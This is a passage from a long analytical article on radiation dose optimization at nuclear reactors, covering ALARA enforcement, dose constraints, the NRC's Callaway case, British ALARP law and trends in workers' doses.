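Quad Cities greatly reduced its outage dose by applying such methods throughout an outage. The collective dose at its first reactor fell from 8.6 person-sieverts (860 person-rem) in the 2002 refuelling outage to 1.9 person-sieverts (190 person-rem) in the 2007 outage, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. At today's value of $7,300 per person-rem, that reduction is worth about $4.9 million. For comparison, the average American light-water reactor had a collective dose of 53 person-rem in all of 2024, according to the NRC.

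However, 2002 was an unusually bad year at Quad Cities. Disturbances in the water chemistry had raised dose rates in the pipework, and an increase in the reactor's power had caused equipment problems. The plant would have had commercial reasons to fix much of this anyway. For example, a new steam dryer also increased the plant's capacity. The comparison therefore overstates what dose planning achieved by itself.

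Some of the plant's rules were stricter than the formula could justify. Managers had to answer at daily planning meetings for overruns of 0.01 mSv, or a thousandth of a rem. At $7,300 per person-rem, avoiding that dose is worth $7.30, which would pay for only a few minutes of a manager's time. Such a rule might still be worthwhile if it makes crews more careful in general.

### The main ways to reduce dose

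A worker's dose depends on the strength of the source, the shielding, the distance and the time spent nearby. ICRP's draft gives priority to measures at the source where feasible, because they protect everyone who works near it. Maintenance crews at water-cooled reactors get much of their dose from cobalt-60.

Plants can lower dose rates by reducing the cobalt in their cooling water. Ordinary cobalt enters the water as metal parts corrode and wear. The water carries it through the core, where some of it absorbs neutrons and becomes cobalt-60, and then deposits it on the inside of pipes far from the fuel. A major source is Stellite, a family of hard, wear-resistant cobalt alloys. Quad Cities replaced turbine blades that had Stellite shields. Since cobalt-60 takes more than five years to lose half its radioactivity, cutting the supply lowers dose rates only gradually. A plant that wants faster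 results can dissolve existing deposits with chemicals, as Quad Cities did in its recirculation pipes.

**Water chemistry.** Operators adjust the acidity of the water to slow corrosion and influence where corrosion products settle. Many also inject small amounts of zinc, which takes up places in the oxide layer on pipe walls that cobalt would otherwise fill. Boiling water reactors adopted zinc in the 1980s and pressurized water reactors in the 1990s, according to VTT, a Finnish research centre. In pressurized water reactors, zinc also makes some metal parts less likely to crack. The results of chemistry programmes vary widely, and an expert group at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) was asked to consider their effects on safety and operations as well as on dose.

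Measures against cobalt can be hard to justify for a single job but worthwhile over many years. Suppose replacing a set of valves costs $500,000 and saves 10 person-rem a year. At $7,300 per person-rem, the saving is worth $73,000 a year, so the valves take about seven years to pay for themselves, or longer if the operator discounts future benefits. Replacing them is probably worthwhile at a reactor with twenty years left, but not at one that will close in three.

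**Shielding.** Roughly 12 mm of lead halves the gamma radiation from cobalt-60, and twice that thickness leaves about a quarter. Crews hang lead blankets on pipes or stack lead bricks beside the pipes. Shielding is most useful when many people will work in the same place, because installing and removing it adds the same dose however long they work there.

**Remote tools.** Doubling the distance from a small source cuts the dose rate to about a quarter, so even a long-handled wrench can help. Cameras let supervisors and inspectors watch from outside, and robots can inspect or weld in places where a person would quickly receive a high dose. These tools are expensive, and they can increase the dose if they break down and someone has to go in to retrieve them.

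A crew can rehearse a repair on a full-size model in a clean workshop, where an extra hour adds wages but no dose. Workers can discover in the workshop that a spanner doesn't fit or that two people can't reach the same flange at once. A well-rehearsed crew also finishes sooner and is less likely to have to redo the work. If the repair is delaying the reactor's restart, the plant might pay for the rehearsal even if it placed no value on reducing dose.

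## Dose constraints and other working levels below the limit

An employer planning a job usually starts by choosing a dose level below the legal limit and discarding any plan that would give someone more. When that level covers only one source of radiation, ICRP calls it a dose constraint. Regulators and employers also use other working levels. An investigation level triggers an inquiry into a dose someone has already received, an administrative control level triggers a request for a manager's approval, and a design objective gives engineers a target for a plant's releases.

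Suppose the plant in the valve example sets a constraint of 10 mSv per worker for the repair. Option A, with no extra protection, gives each of the ten workers 20 mSv, so the planners drop it. They also drop any version of option B (shielding) in which two workers take 40 mSv each. They keep shielding with the dose shared equally, which gives each worker 8 mSv, and the options that add rehearsal and the remote tool, then compare the costs of these remaining options.

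Whether the constraint changes the employer's choice depends on the dollar value of a person-rem. At the NRC's 1995 value of $2,000, option A has a total cost of $40,000 and option B $46,000, so an employer guided only by the formula would not buy the shielding. The constraint forces the purchase and raises the total by $6,000, so it binds even though the 50 mSv limit does not. At today's value of $7,300, the employer would buy the shielding even without the constraint.

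### How a constraint differs from a limit

A dose constraint applies to one source, whereas a limit applies to a person's total dose. Planners compare the constraint with expected future doses. NEA's *Dose constraints* (2011), a report by an expert group on workers' exposure, quotes ICRP's explanation that decisions about protection can influence only future doses.

Suppose the crew expects 8 mSv each, but a bolt shears and one worker receives 11. The employer has broken no limit. ICRP wants the employer to find out why the plan failed, but holds that the excess alone "should not necessarily prompt regulatory action". *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009) endorsed that view on behalf of Britain's Health Protection Agency.

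ICRP warns against treating a dose constraint as a target, because the best option may give a dose well below it. Planners who accept 8 mSv under a 10 mSv constraint still have to ask whether rehearsing the work, which would reduce the dose to 4 mSv, is worth the cost.

Operators normally choose the dose constraint for workers, since they know the jobs and hold the dose records. Regulators set or approve the constraint for the public, because no single operator knows what dose a neighbour receives from other operators' plants.

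### Sharing one limit among several sources

If four plants near a village each give its most exposed resident 0.4 mSv a year, that resident receives 1.6 mSv a year in total. This exceeds the public limit of 1 mSv, even though each plant's contribution is well under it.

If d₁, d₂ and so on are one person's doses from each source, the limit requires

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + … ≤ L,

but each operator controls only one term. A regulator can solve this by giving each source its own constraint, c₁, c₂ and so on, and making sure that the constraints that apply to the same person add up to no more than L. Each operator can then plan alone. With British regulators' maximum of 0.3 mSv per source, a resident could live near three sources at their constraints and receive 0.9 mSv.

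The arithmetic fails if operators can choose what counts as a source. A company that described one site as five sources could claim 1.5 mSv. ICRP warns against this, and British policy treats a group of facilities as one source if an operator can optimize their waste disposal as a whole. British rules also give a figure of 0.5 mSv for all discharges from a single site.

Contractors who move between nuclear plants have the same problem, because doses received under several employers may count toward one person's annual limit. Forsmark, a Swedish plant, told NEA that it aimed to give no contractor more than 15 mSv a year on its site. It generally barred contractors from further work in radiation areas once their total for the year passed 18 mSv. Leibstadt, in Switzerland, required each contractor's employer to cap the worker's annual dose at 20 mSv or less. It would have turned away an American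 whose employer allowed 30 mSv, although that is legal in the United States.

### The main working levels and their values

| Working level | Value per year | What follows if a plan or dose exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP's range for constraints on public exposure | Up to 1 mSv | Planners reject the option |
| ICRP's range for constraints on workers' exposure | 1–20 mSv | Planners reject the option |
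| British constraint for a new source of public exposure | At most 0.3 mSv | The regulator expects a better plan |
| British investigation level for workers | 15 mSv, or a lower figure the employer chooses | The employer investigates |
| Department of Energy administrative control level | 20 mSv | A higher dose needs approval |
| NRC design objectives, whole body, for each light-water reactor | 0.03 mSv from liquids, 0.05 mSv from gases | Releases at twice the planned rate over a quarter require an investigation and a report |
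| NRC constraint on airborne emissions from other licence holders | 0.1 mSv | The licence holder reports the excess and corrects the cause |

ICRP gives ranges for dose constraints and leaves the exact values to national authorities and operators. The range for workers is higher than the range for the public because workers usually benefit from the activity that exposes them, whereas a plant's neighbours may get little or no direct benefit.

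In England and Wales, *The Basic Safety Standards Directive* (2022), part of the environmental permitting rules, requires regulators to keep public doses from radioactive waste within the limits and as low as reasonably achievable. The 0.3 mSv constraint applies in addition to both duties. Cooper and colleagues stressed that it was a maximum and advised the government to choose a value below 0.15 mSv for new nuclear power stations. Designers can reduce releases more easily before a plant exists, and estimates of radiation's harm may change while the plant is being planned and built. Cooper and colleagues recommended no figure for workers, because what is achievable varies too much between jobs.

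Britain's 1999 regulations introduced the 15 mSv investigation level for workers, and the 2017 regulations that replaced them kept it. The first time a worker's dose exceeds this level in a calendar year, the employer must investigate whether it is still doing everything reasonable to restrict exposure.

When NEA surveyed national practice in 2011, the Department of Energy (DOE) had its 20 mSv control level and a design objective of 10 mSv a year for workers in new facilities. An approval rule cannot prevent a dose from an accident, such as the one at Los Alamos in 2020.

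The NRC's design objectives appear in the same rule as its old figure of $1,000 per person-rem. An applicant for a reactor licence must show that the plant will meet the objectives, which are set below the dose limit. The applicant must then reduce doses further by adding waste treatment equipment, starting with the most cost-effective, as long as each item costs less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided among people within 50 miles. The NRC's 2026 proposal would also change its effluent values.

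### From the public limit to a neighbour's dose

The legal dose limit for someone living beside an American reactor is 1 mSv a year. A separate Environmental Protection Agency standard caps the dose from the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from milling uranium to generating electricity, at a quarter of that, 0.25 mSv. This is legally another limit, but it acts as a constraint because it leaves room for other sources. The NRC's design objectives allow one reactor 0.03 mSv through water and 0.05 mSv through air, or 0.08 mSv if the same person receives both. The estimated dose to people living within a few miles of a plant is 0.001 mSv.

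The design objectives are about a twelfth of the public limit, and the estimated dose is about an eightieth of the design objectives. This comparison makes the plants look somewhat better than they are, since the objectives protect the most exposed person and the estimate describes neighbours in general. Even so, doses from typical releases seem to be far below the lowest official number. These four numbers are consistent with two explanations. Operators may have installed equipment to meet the objectives and found that it cut releases much more than they needed, as with the shielding wall described earlier. Or they may have kept reducing releases after meeting the objectives because further reductions cost little.

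### From a worker's limit to a dosimeter alarm

For workers, the steps between the limit and the actual dose are mostly company rules. NEA recorded those of Exelon Nuclear, then the largest reactor operator in the United States:

- Up to 20 mSv a year, a worker needed no special approval.
- From 20 to 30 mSv, the group's supervisor and the radiation protection manager had to agree.
- From 30 to 40 mSv, the vice-president in charge of the site had to agree.
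- From 40 mSv to the legal limit of 50, the decision went to an executive vice-president.

Each job also has its own dose levels, set below these annual figures. In the valve example, a work permit for option C would list a planned dose of about 4 mSv per worker. Each entry has its own alarm level. Forsmark set its electronic dosimeters to sound at 0.5 mSv, and only radiation protection staff could change the setting.

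The American dose record for 2024 fits this pattern, since only 17 reactor workers reached 20 mSv. Managers who must sign for a high dose have a reason to find another worker or a better method. But most doses were far lower, so the work may not have required higher ones. A cluster of doses just below 20 mSv would be stronger evidence that the approval rules kept doses down.

Industrial radiography offers a rough comparison with reactors. The NEA found that American reactor operators commonly used planning values, while many industrial, medical and research users applied them less rigorously. Most of the people in the NRC's report who reached 20 mSv were radiographers, but radiographers carry strong portable sources to places without fixed shielding, so their doses would probably be higher than reactor workers' even under identical rules.

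British operators had a lower legal limit, which left them less room. Sizewell B's owner set a company level of 10 mSv a year, half the legal limit of 20. In exceptional circumstances a corporate director could approve a higher dose, but only the chief nuclear officer could approve one above 15 mSv. By the time of the survey, nobody had needed approval for a dose above 15 mSv.

### What the Nuclear Energy Agency's expert group found

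The expert group drew on a 2010 survey of European regulators about work outside the nuclear industry and a survey of reactor operators about their own rules. Eight of the eleven countries whose answers NEA published said they used dose constraints for workers, but they meant quite different things by the term.

Ireland's regulator required designers of new facilities to plan for no more than 1 mSv a year per worker. That figure had no legal force once the building opened, though employers had to investigate any practice that gave someone 2 mSv within sixteen weeks. In Switzerland, the laboratories that read workers' badges had to report any dose above 2 mSv in one monitoring period. The regulator then sent a questionnaire asking what had caused the dose and how to prevent a repeat. Spanish radiography firms agreed dose values with their regulator and wrote them into a binding operating manual.

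Most nuclear operators used their working levels as benchmarks for doses that workers had already received, although ICRP had intended constraints mainly for choosing between designs and plans in advance. Some companies set theirs only to avoid reaching the legal limit. Tokyo Electric Power, for instance, looked more closely at workers who exceeded 18 mSv in a year or 80 mSv in five years, against legal limits of 50 and 100 mSv.

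Électricité de France (EDF) aimed to have fewer than 420 of roughly 42,000 workers above 10 mSv, and fewer than 55 above 14 mSv, in any twelve months. It revised both targets every year, aiming to cut them by 5–10%. A company with targets like these can never settle for its current doses, but the targets will eventually demand reductions that cost more than they are worth.

A constraint can also do harm if planners apply it mechanically. Suppose the plant lowers its constraint for the valve repair to 5 mSv. With shielding alone, ten workers would receive 8 mSv each, so the planners could add rehearsal or bring in ten more workers. If each newcomer adds 1 mSv to the collective dose while getting to the valve and learning the task, twenty people share 90 person-mSv instead of ten sharing 80. Each receives 4.5 mSv, which meets the constraint, but under LNT this plan causes more expected cancers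 than using ten workers. NEA lists other side effects to check for, such as heat stress and poorer work by less experienced crews.

### Whether a constraint becomes a second limit

Nuclear operators told the expert group that they did not want another enforceable number. They worry that a regulator could introduce a constraint as a planning aid and later punish anyone who exceeded it, which would lower the legal limit without anyone openly deciding to. A worker who developed cancer might also argue in court that an employer who exceeded a constraint had failed in its duty of care.

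A committee of Japan's Radiation Council had a related objection. In 2011 it proposed leaving dose constraints for workers out of national rules, reasoning that employers already kept doses below the limit and that uniform constraints would interfere with methods suited to each workplace.

ICRP says that constraints "are not to be used or understood as prescriptive regulatory limits", though it admits that in many languages the word suggests a rigid limit. The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), which brings together national societies of radiation protection professionals, also writes in its principles on what counts as reasonable that constraints are "not direct limits, and must never be considered as such". It sees their purpose as fairness, since they narrow the range of doses among the people exposed.

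Regulators don't always follow these principles in practice. Sweden's regulator said it essentially used constraints as secondary limits, and that they had lowered doses economically, for example through lead in walls. Spain's regulator denied that its values were secondary limits, yet radiography firms had to comply with them or could face penalties. In the United States, NEA found that the NRC requirements most like constraints were mostly enforceable as limits. Ireland's design figure is the clearest example of a value that didn't act as a limit, because nobody could enforce it after a building opened.

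Even without a penalty, a working level can change behaviour. Suppose that exceeding 20 mSv costs a company $5,000 in staff time for approvals and an investigation, and that a worker is heading for 21 mSv. At $7,300 per person-rem, avoiding the last millisievert is worth $730 for the worker's health. The company would pay up to $5,730 to avoid it, because it would also avoid the paperwork. If avoiding it would cost more than that, the company could accept the dose, which a limit would not allow. For a worker heading for 19 mSv, avoiding a millisievert is worth only the $730, because the dose is already below the level.

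The objection is therefore largely right about levels that managers or regulators apply to actual doses, and mostly wrong about figures used only in design. People credit open-ended reduction with some results that are due to working levels below the limit. Those levels explain why few reactor workers exceed 20 mSv better than they explain why the average is 1.4 mSv, because a company at that average would not avoid any approvals or investigations by reducing doses further.

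IRPA sees no automatic need to reduce doses or formally demonstrate ALARA when doses are a small fraction of a limit, by which it means about a tenth at most. Under a 20 mSv limit, that would be 2 mSv, which is above the average dose for American reactor workers. But IRPA does not recommend a fixed cut-off, partly because cheap improvements are often still possible at low doses, and partly because people might assume that every dose above the cut-off required action.

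These lower levels result partly from the duty to optimize. ICRP advises employers to base constraints on the doses that well-managed operations already achieve, and NEA adds that a new plant's constraint should normally be no higher than current doses in similar jobs. When operators find a way to cut doses in one generation of plants, the next generation can start from a lower constraint. If operators stopped looking for such improvements, they could keep their existing working levels but would have no new results to justify lowering them.

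## How inspectors enforce a duty that has no number

An inspector can tell from a dose record whether a worker has exceeded the 50 mSv limit, but not whether a dose of 6 mSv was as low as reasonably achievable. That depends on what the employer could have done and what it would have cost, so inspectors spend most of their effort examining how the operator planned and ran the work.

### What the American rule requires

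One sentence of federal regulation sets out the duty. *Radiation protection programs* (eCFR, 1991) requires licence holders to "use, to the extent practical, procedures and engineering controls" to keep doses to workers and the public as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). An operator who neglects sensible methods breaks the rule, whatever the resulting dose.

The text now uses "practical" where an earlier version used "practicable". A question in the NRC's *Health Physics Questions and Answers* pointed out that "practicable" might cover measures that look feasible but are untried, while "practical" suggests good judgement and proven success.

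When the NRC adopted the rule in 1991, it said it would look for measures to track exposures and, if necessary, reduce them. It would not ask whether doses were at an absolute minimum or the operator had used every possible method. The agency admitted that this test was subjective.

The NRC took the same position in 2021, when it rejected three petitions to abandon LNT. The petitioners wanted to drop ALARA because they believed low doses are good for people, and some commenters added that ALARA had imposed excessive costs and held back the industry. The NRC replied that ALARA already takes reasonableness into account.

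Inspectors pick a few jobs and follow them. The NRC (2020) instructs them to verify that the planning matched the risk, that the planners chose suitable ways to reduce dose and set reasonable dose goals, and that the plan included points where work had to pause for a radiation check. They also check that radiation protection staff have the authority to stop a job and that managers audit the programme at least once a year. At reactors, the NRC has preferred to inspect during outages, when its staff can watch the planning and the work directly.

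### How the NRC graded failures of dose planning

The NRC gives each reactor inspection finding a colour. Green is the least serious, followed by white, yellow and red. A white finding has low to moderate importance to safety and can lead to extra inspections.

From 2000 until August 2026, the agency also used colours to grade failures to keep doses ALARA. The 2008 revision of the NRC's *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* applied to failures in planning or controlling work. Together with the screening rules that preceded it, it worked like this:

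1. Inspectors compared a job's actual collective dose with the planned dose. They normally treated the failure as minor unless the job had gone more than 50% over its plan and had also exceeded 5 person-rem.
2. They looked at the plant's collective dose, averaged over three years. If it was no more than 135 person-rem per reactor for a pressurized water reactor, or 240 for a boiling water reactor, the finding was green.
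3. At a plant above that average, a job of more than 25 person-rem earned a white finding.
4. Smaller jobs earned a white finding only if the plant had more than four of them in the assessment period.

If the work changed in a way nobody could reasonably have expected, inspectors counted the extra dose as planned. Managers could also set ambitious targets without fear of being penalized for missing them, because inspectors ignored "stretch goals" and used the realistic estimate.

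The NRC's *Technical Basis for Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2005) explains these numbers. The 50% margin reflected how accurately planners could be expected to predict a dose. The 5 person-rem figure was a dose at which any operator should review and track a job, though most reactors already did so at 1 person-rem. The three-year averages of 135 and 240 were the industry medians when the programme began.

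The valve repair described earlier would have passed easily. The crew received 4.8 person-rem against a planned 4, which is only 20% over the plan and below 5 person-rem. If poor planning had raised the dose to 7 person-rem, the job would have been 75% over the plan and inspectors could have recorded a finding.

At most plants, that finding would have been green, because the NRC never lowered the old medians as doses fell. A plant that stayed at the 2024 average of 53 person-rem per reactor for three years could not receive a white finding for ALARA, no matter how badly it planned a job.

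Comparing planned and actual doses also rewards high estimates. If the planners had estimated 5 person-rem instead of 4, an actual dose of 7 would have been only 40% over. A plant that chose option A, with no extra protection, could plan for 20 person-rem, receive 20 and show no overrun. To catch that, an inspector has to judge whether the plan was reasonable, which brings back the subjectivity that the thresholds were meant to reduce.

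### The Callaway outage

Union Electric committed a violation at its Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri without breaching a dose limit. The company estimated that workers would receive 165 person-rem during a refuelling outage in late 1999, but they received 305, or 85% more. According to the NRC's letter to the company, *EA-00-208* (2001), nobody exceeded a limit, but poor practices accounted for a significant part of the increase.

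The inspectors identified five failures:

- Crews worked near the reactor's coolant pipes soon after shutdown, when chemical cleaning had temporarily raised dose rates, without enough protection to compensate.
- They worked near the steam generators before anyone had flushed the drains.
- They worked on the steam generators and coolant pumps without water in the generators' secondary sides, which would have lowered dose rates.
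- Contract workers had too little practice on mock-ups.
- Radiation protection staff and the main contractor communicated badly, so some jobs ran in a poor order.

The NRC issued three white findings. One was for scaffolding work and another was for the inspection and repair of steam generator tubes, because each job had exceeded 25 person-rem. The third covered four smaller jobs together. (At the time, more than two such jobs in 18 months were enough for a white finding. In 2002, the NRC raised the threshold to more than four in a calendar year.) Callaway could receive white findings only because its three-year average was above 135 person-rem, as the NRC had noted in its inspection report.

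Union Electric argued that the NRC had invented a new requirement for accurate dose estimates. Merschoff (2001), in *Results of Callaway Plant Backfit Claim*, reported that an agency panel had rejected this argument. The panel held that missing an estimate is not a violation, and that inspectors can cite an ALARA violation without mentioning an estimate. Union Electric had broken the rule because it could have avoided part of the extra dose through better procedures and controls.

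The penalty was mostly more scrutiny. The company had to send a written explanation, and the NRC (2001) carried out a supplemental inspection that April. The letter imposed no fine. In 1999 the NRC valued each person-rem at $2,000, which puts the extra 140 person-rem at $280,000, and only part of that dose was avoidable.

Today the same outage would receive a green finding at worst. On August 3, 2026, the NRC stopped considering ALARA when it grades findings, citing the 2025 executive order. Under its *Occupational Radiation Safety Significance Determination Process* (2026), only a dose above a legal limit can lead to a white, yellow or red finding. An event in which a worker stayed under the limit by luck could previously have been white or yellow, but is now green. The NRC made this change while it was still taking public comments on its proposal to repeal the ALARA duty itself.

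### The British duty and the burden of proof

The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 require British employers to restrict radiation exposure "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this ALARP, or as low as reasonably practicable. The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than modern radiation law and applies to most workplace dangers, so British courts have had more chances to interpret it than radiation cases alone would have given them.

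The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board had a defence if it could show that securing the roadway had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident happens, a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

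The British test of gross disproportion deliberately favours safety. The ordinary cost comparison rejects a step once its cost per person-rem averted exceeds the value of a person-rem. The British test rejects it only when that cost exceeds k times that value, where k is greater than 1. Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed k. In evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested a k of up to 3 for risks to workers.

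A factor of 3 changes the answer for the valve repair. Rehearsal costs $7,500 per person-rem, so the ordinary comparison, at $7,300, narrowly rejects it. The British test would require it, because tripling $7,300 raises the threshold to $21,900. The test would still not require the remote tool, which costs $30,000 per person-rem, unless the factor k were above about 4.

The two countries also differ in who has to prove what. In a British prosecution, the authorities must show that the employer exposed people to a risk. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 then requires the employer to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In an American enforcement hearing, the NRC's procedural rules normally put the burden of proof on the agency's own staff, because they propose the order. When a company applies for a licence, the burden is on the company.

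At Callaway, the NRC had to identify practical steps that the company had neglected. A British company in the same position would have had to show that those steps were not worth taking. The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good figures for cost or dose, because the side that bears it then loses.

### How "reasonable" can drift into "possible"

Critics of ALARA complain that an operator can never be sure it has done enough. A plant could meet every NRC threshold and still have no official statement that it had. The NRC warned in its technical basis that the three-year averages did not define ALARA, that the dose criteria had no meaning outside the grading of findings, and that nobody should take a green finding to mean that a failure was acceptable.

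In its 2026 proposal, the NRC accepts this criticism. It stands by its 2021 description of the duty, but finds that people have come to expect operators to use any available means of reducing dose, however small the benefit. It attributes this expectation to the threat of enforcement combined with LNT, under which every dose carries some risk. It also thinks the duty could be enforced selectively or inconsistently.

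The complaint is plausible because, after a job, an inspector can nearly always think of something else that would have reduced the dose. Inspectors may issue a finding against a manager who stops too early, but not against one who spends too much. Callaway is weak evidence of a drift toward excessive demands, though, since the NRC faulted the plant for neglecting fairly ordinary measures such as flushing drains and filling steam generators with water. Better evidence would be a case where inspectors demanded a step that cost far more than avoiding the dose was worth.

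The NRC instead states that operators vary widely in how much they will pay to avoid dose, and that their benchmarks generally exceed the agency's own value by a significant margin. It cites only "regulatory experience" for this, and gives no survey, range of values or named plant.

The claim may well be true, but high spending doesn't show that operators have misunderstood the duty. The NRC has attributed these higher values to labour costs, which could also explain the wide variation if some plants have fewer specialists than others. To tell these explanations apart, the NRC could ask operators how they arrived at their figures and whether they would lower them if inspectors stopped checking for ALARA.

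### What radiation protection professionals reply

Many defenders of optimization accept part of the criticism. IRPA wrote its principles on reasonableness because of concerns that practice had drifted towards minimizing exposure, and it suggests that the profession and its regulators may be conservative by habit. It calls for better judgement, which includes not automatically treating the lowest dose anyone has achieved for a job as "best practice" that everyone else must match.

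IRPA wants the effort to be proportionate to the risk. For example, it says precaution should count for less at tens of microsieverts than at tens of millisieverts, where the risk is about a thousand times higher. At low doses, even the cost of looking for improvements can exceed the benefit. Planners should also use realistic dose estimates, because a string of worst-case assumptions can make an expensive measure look worthwhile when it isn't. And they should count other hazards, since a measure that reduces radiation can increase the total risk to a worker.

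ICRP's 2018 publication on the ethics of radiation protection, which IRPA quotes, defines reasonableness as making rational, informed and impartial decisions that respect other people's views, goals and conflicting interests. ICRP had already stated that the best option is not necessarily the one with the lowest dose.

These replies show that the drift is a misuse of the principle, but an operator can't tell from them when to stop. ICRP's definition only describes how to make a decision well, and IRPA says no automatic process can replace judgement. IRPA also thinks financial considerations have become much less visible in these decisions, and wants more work on how to bring them back.

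### Whether a published stopping point would help

The NRC could keep the duty but publish a cost above which it no longer applies. For example, a rule might state that no operator has to take a step costing more than $7,300 per person-rem avoided, with the figure updated every year. To fault a plant, inspectors would then have to identify a step below that cost that the plant had neglected. In the valve repair, they could fault a plant for leaving out the shielding, at $2,500 per person-rem, but could not require the remote tool, which costs more than the rule allows them to demand.

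The NRC already has a model for this in its rule on reactors' radioactive waste systems, which requires equipment only if it costs no more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. A British-style rule could use a multiple of the standard value instead. Either version would leave operators free to spend more.

A price would also have made the Callaway dispute clearer. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting a day for dose rates to fall would have cost $400,000 in lost electricity sales and saved 20 person-rem. That is $20,000 per person-rem, ten times the NRC's value at the time, so the company could have defended its decision not to wait. If filling the steam generators earlier would have saved the same dose for $10,000, or $500 per person-rem, the company could not have defended its failure to do so on grounds of cost.

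A price is a better stopping point than a dose below which the duty no longer applies. Proposed cut-offs have ranged from 0.01 mSv a year to about 5–10% of the relevant limit. Any of them would remove the duty to make the cheap improvements that IRPA expects even at low doses. With a price as the stopping point, the duty would cover cheap improvements but not expensive ones, whatever the dose.

The NRC argues that clarifying what ALARA means would not, on its own, solve the problem permanently. Its own history supports this. It explained in both 1991 and 2021 that operators need not use every possible method to reduce doses, and it now reports that practice drifted toward using them all anyway. But neither explanation gave operators a number they could cite in their defence, as a binding price would, so the failure of those explanations is little evidence of how such a price would work.

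A price would not remove all the subjectivity. Inspectors and operators could still disagree about how much dose a step would save, or how much of a training programme's cost to assign to one repair. Someone would have to decide whether to set a higher price for high individual doses. A published figure can become outdated, as the $1,000 value from 1975 and the old industry medians did. A price would also do little to prevent selective enforcement, because inspectors would still choose which jobs to examine.

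Even so, it would address the most serious part of the complaint, that the duty has no end. An operator with reasonable estimates could show that every remaining step cost too much, and an inspector who disagreed would have to say which estimate was wrong. The NRC could add the number this requires, and a rule about who must justify it, without repealing the duty.

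## Whether optimization caused the low doses

American reactor workers with a measurable dose averaged 1.4 mSv in 2024, well below the limit of 50 mSv. The duty to optimize might explain the low average, but so might work that involves little radiation, better equipment, pressure to keep outages short, industry rankings or fear of lawsuits.

Nobody has compared otherwise identical plants with and without the duty to optimize, so the evidence comes from weaker comparisons. These cover one country over time, countries with different limits, patients (who have no dose limit), aircrew (who can do little about their dose), and the United States before and after the duty became enforceable there.

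### American reactors under a steady limit

According to the NRC, the average collective dose at an American light-water reactor was 753 person-rem in 1983, about 50 more than the year before. *Errata for 1991 LWR Occupational Dose Data Report* (Hinson 1992) gave an average of 257 for 1991. The NRC reported 53 for 2024, 93% less than in 1983.

| Year | Average collective dose per reactor (person-rem) |
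|---|---|
| 1983 | 753 |
| 1990 | 333 |
| 1991 | 257 |
| 1994 | 203 |
| 2004 | 100 |
| 2016 | 54 |
| 2024 | 53 |

In practice, the limit hardly changed in that time. Until the early 1990s, a worker with a full dose history could receive 3 rem in a quarter, and so 12 rem in a year, as long as the lifetime total stayed below 5 rem for every year past the age of 18. The 1991 rule replaced this with a flat 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. Even under the old rule, only 15 of roughly 200,000 monitored people exceeded 5 rem in 1985, according to the NRC.

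From 1994 to 2024, the number of people per reactor with a measurable dose fell by 28%, and their average dose fell by 64%, so plants did not achieve the fall by spreading the same dose over more people.

An unchanged limit cannot by itself explain a 93% fall in doses. The NRC thinks the trend suggests that operators have succeeded with ALARA. But better equipment or shorter outages could have produced the same trend.

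Measuring the decline from 1983 also makes it look larger, because work ordered after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island raised doses that year. The NRC had required extensive changes to existing plants, and crews made many of them in radiation areas. The agency lists the completion of that work among the reasons for the later decline. Hinson reports that the 111 reactors operating in 1991 had a lower total dose, 28,521 person-rem, than the 57 operating in 1977. The 1977 average must therefore have been above 500 person-rem per reactor. If doses would otherwise have stayed near that level, the Three Mile Island work added at most about 250 person-rem to the 1983 average of 753. That part of the dose would have ended with the work, even without optimization.

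### Countries with a limit of 20 mSv

If the legal limit were the main influence on doses, reactor workers in countries with a 20 mSv limit should receive lower doses than those in the United States. The United States might have adopted that limit too, but in December 2012 the NRC's commissioners refused to let their staff develop the technical case for it.

In effect, the commissioners chose to improve optimization rather than lower the limit. According to the NRC's *Options to Revise Radiation Protection Regulations and Guidance*, they allowed the staff to draft a case for updating the methods of calculating dose. They also directed the staff to improve the ALARA guidance for users who needed it, improve dose reporting, and keep discussing how to protect people near the existing limit, with one option being to tighten restrictions on workers as their cumulative dose rose.

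Even the technical update never got past a notice. In 2014 NRC staff asked for public comment and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that its safety benefits justified the cost. The NRC ended the whole rulemaking in December 2016 as part of an agency-wide review of priorities, and concluded that the existing rules protected people adequately.

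The refusal allows a natural comparison between American and European reactors. The next table averages three years of figures from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Thirty-Second Annual Report of the ISOE Programme* (2025), because a single year's figures depend heavily on which plants refuelled. The European limits are 20 mSv a year, in some cases averaged over five years.

| Country | Annual limit | Pressurized water reactors, 2020–2022 (person-sieverts per reactor) | Boiling water reactors, 2020–2022 (person-sieverts per reactor) |
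|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 mSv | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| France | 20 mSv | 0.68 | – |
| Spain | 20 mSv | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Sweden | 20 mSv | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Switzerland | 20 mSv | 0.24 | 2.10 |
| Finland | 20 mSv | – | 0.39 |

For pressurized water reactors, the lower limit makes no obvious difference. The American average dose is about the same as Spain's and less than half of France's. American boiling water reactors have higher doses than most of the European ones. However, the Spanish and Swiss figures each describe a single reactor, and the Swiss one had a collective dose of 3.60 person-sieverts in 2021 alone.

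Countries differ in the age and design of their plants and in how much repair work they do in a given year. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns against using these figures to judge the quality of a country's radiation protection.

The number of people with high doses shows the effect of a limit better than collective dose does. At American reactors, 548 people received 20 mSv or more in 1994, according to the NRC. The number was still 356 in 2002, but it had fallen to 17 by 2024. American reactors now nearly meet the ICRP's lower limit, though no law requires them to. The ICRP's number may have influenced them anyway, since companies such as Exelon required special approval for a worker to exceed 20 mSv.

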